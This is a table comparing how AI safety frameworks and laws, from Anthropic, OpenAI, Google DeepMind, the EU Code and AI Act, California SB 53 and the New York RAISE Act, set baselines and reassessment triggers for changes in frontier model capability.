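| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026): extra analysis of public models | All models already analysed in public | Significantly greater capability | Not reliably, because system cards move the baseline |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Existing capability and safeguards reports | New frontier model, or a significant change in capability or conditions | Possible, but no number or interval |
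| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Earlier version, not specified | First release, new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Unclear |
| EU Code: Model Report | Model as last reported | Reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold; every six months for the most capable models | Yes, including changes in behaviour |
| EU Code: similarly safe or safer | Safe reference model | Failing any of the conditions for similarity | Yes, unless companies may chain references |
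| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Assessed system and fixed requirements | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Not explicitly, though fixed requirements limit the total |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | "Existing" model, not defined | New or substantially modified model | Depends on the developer's own definition |
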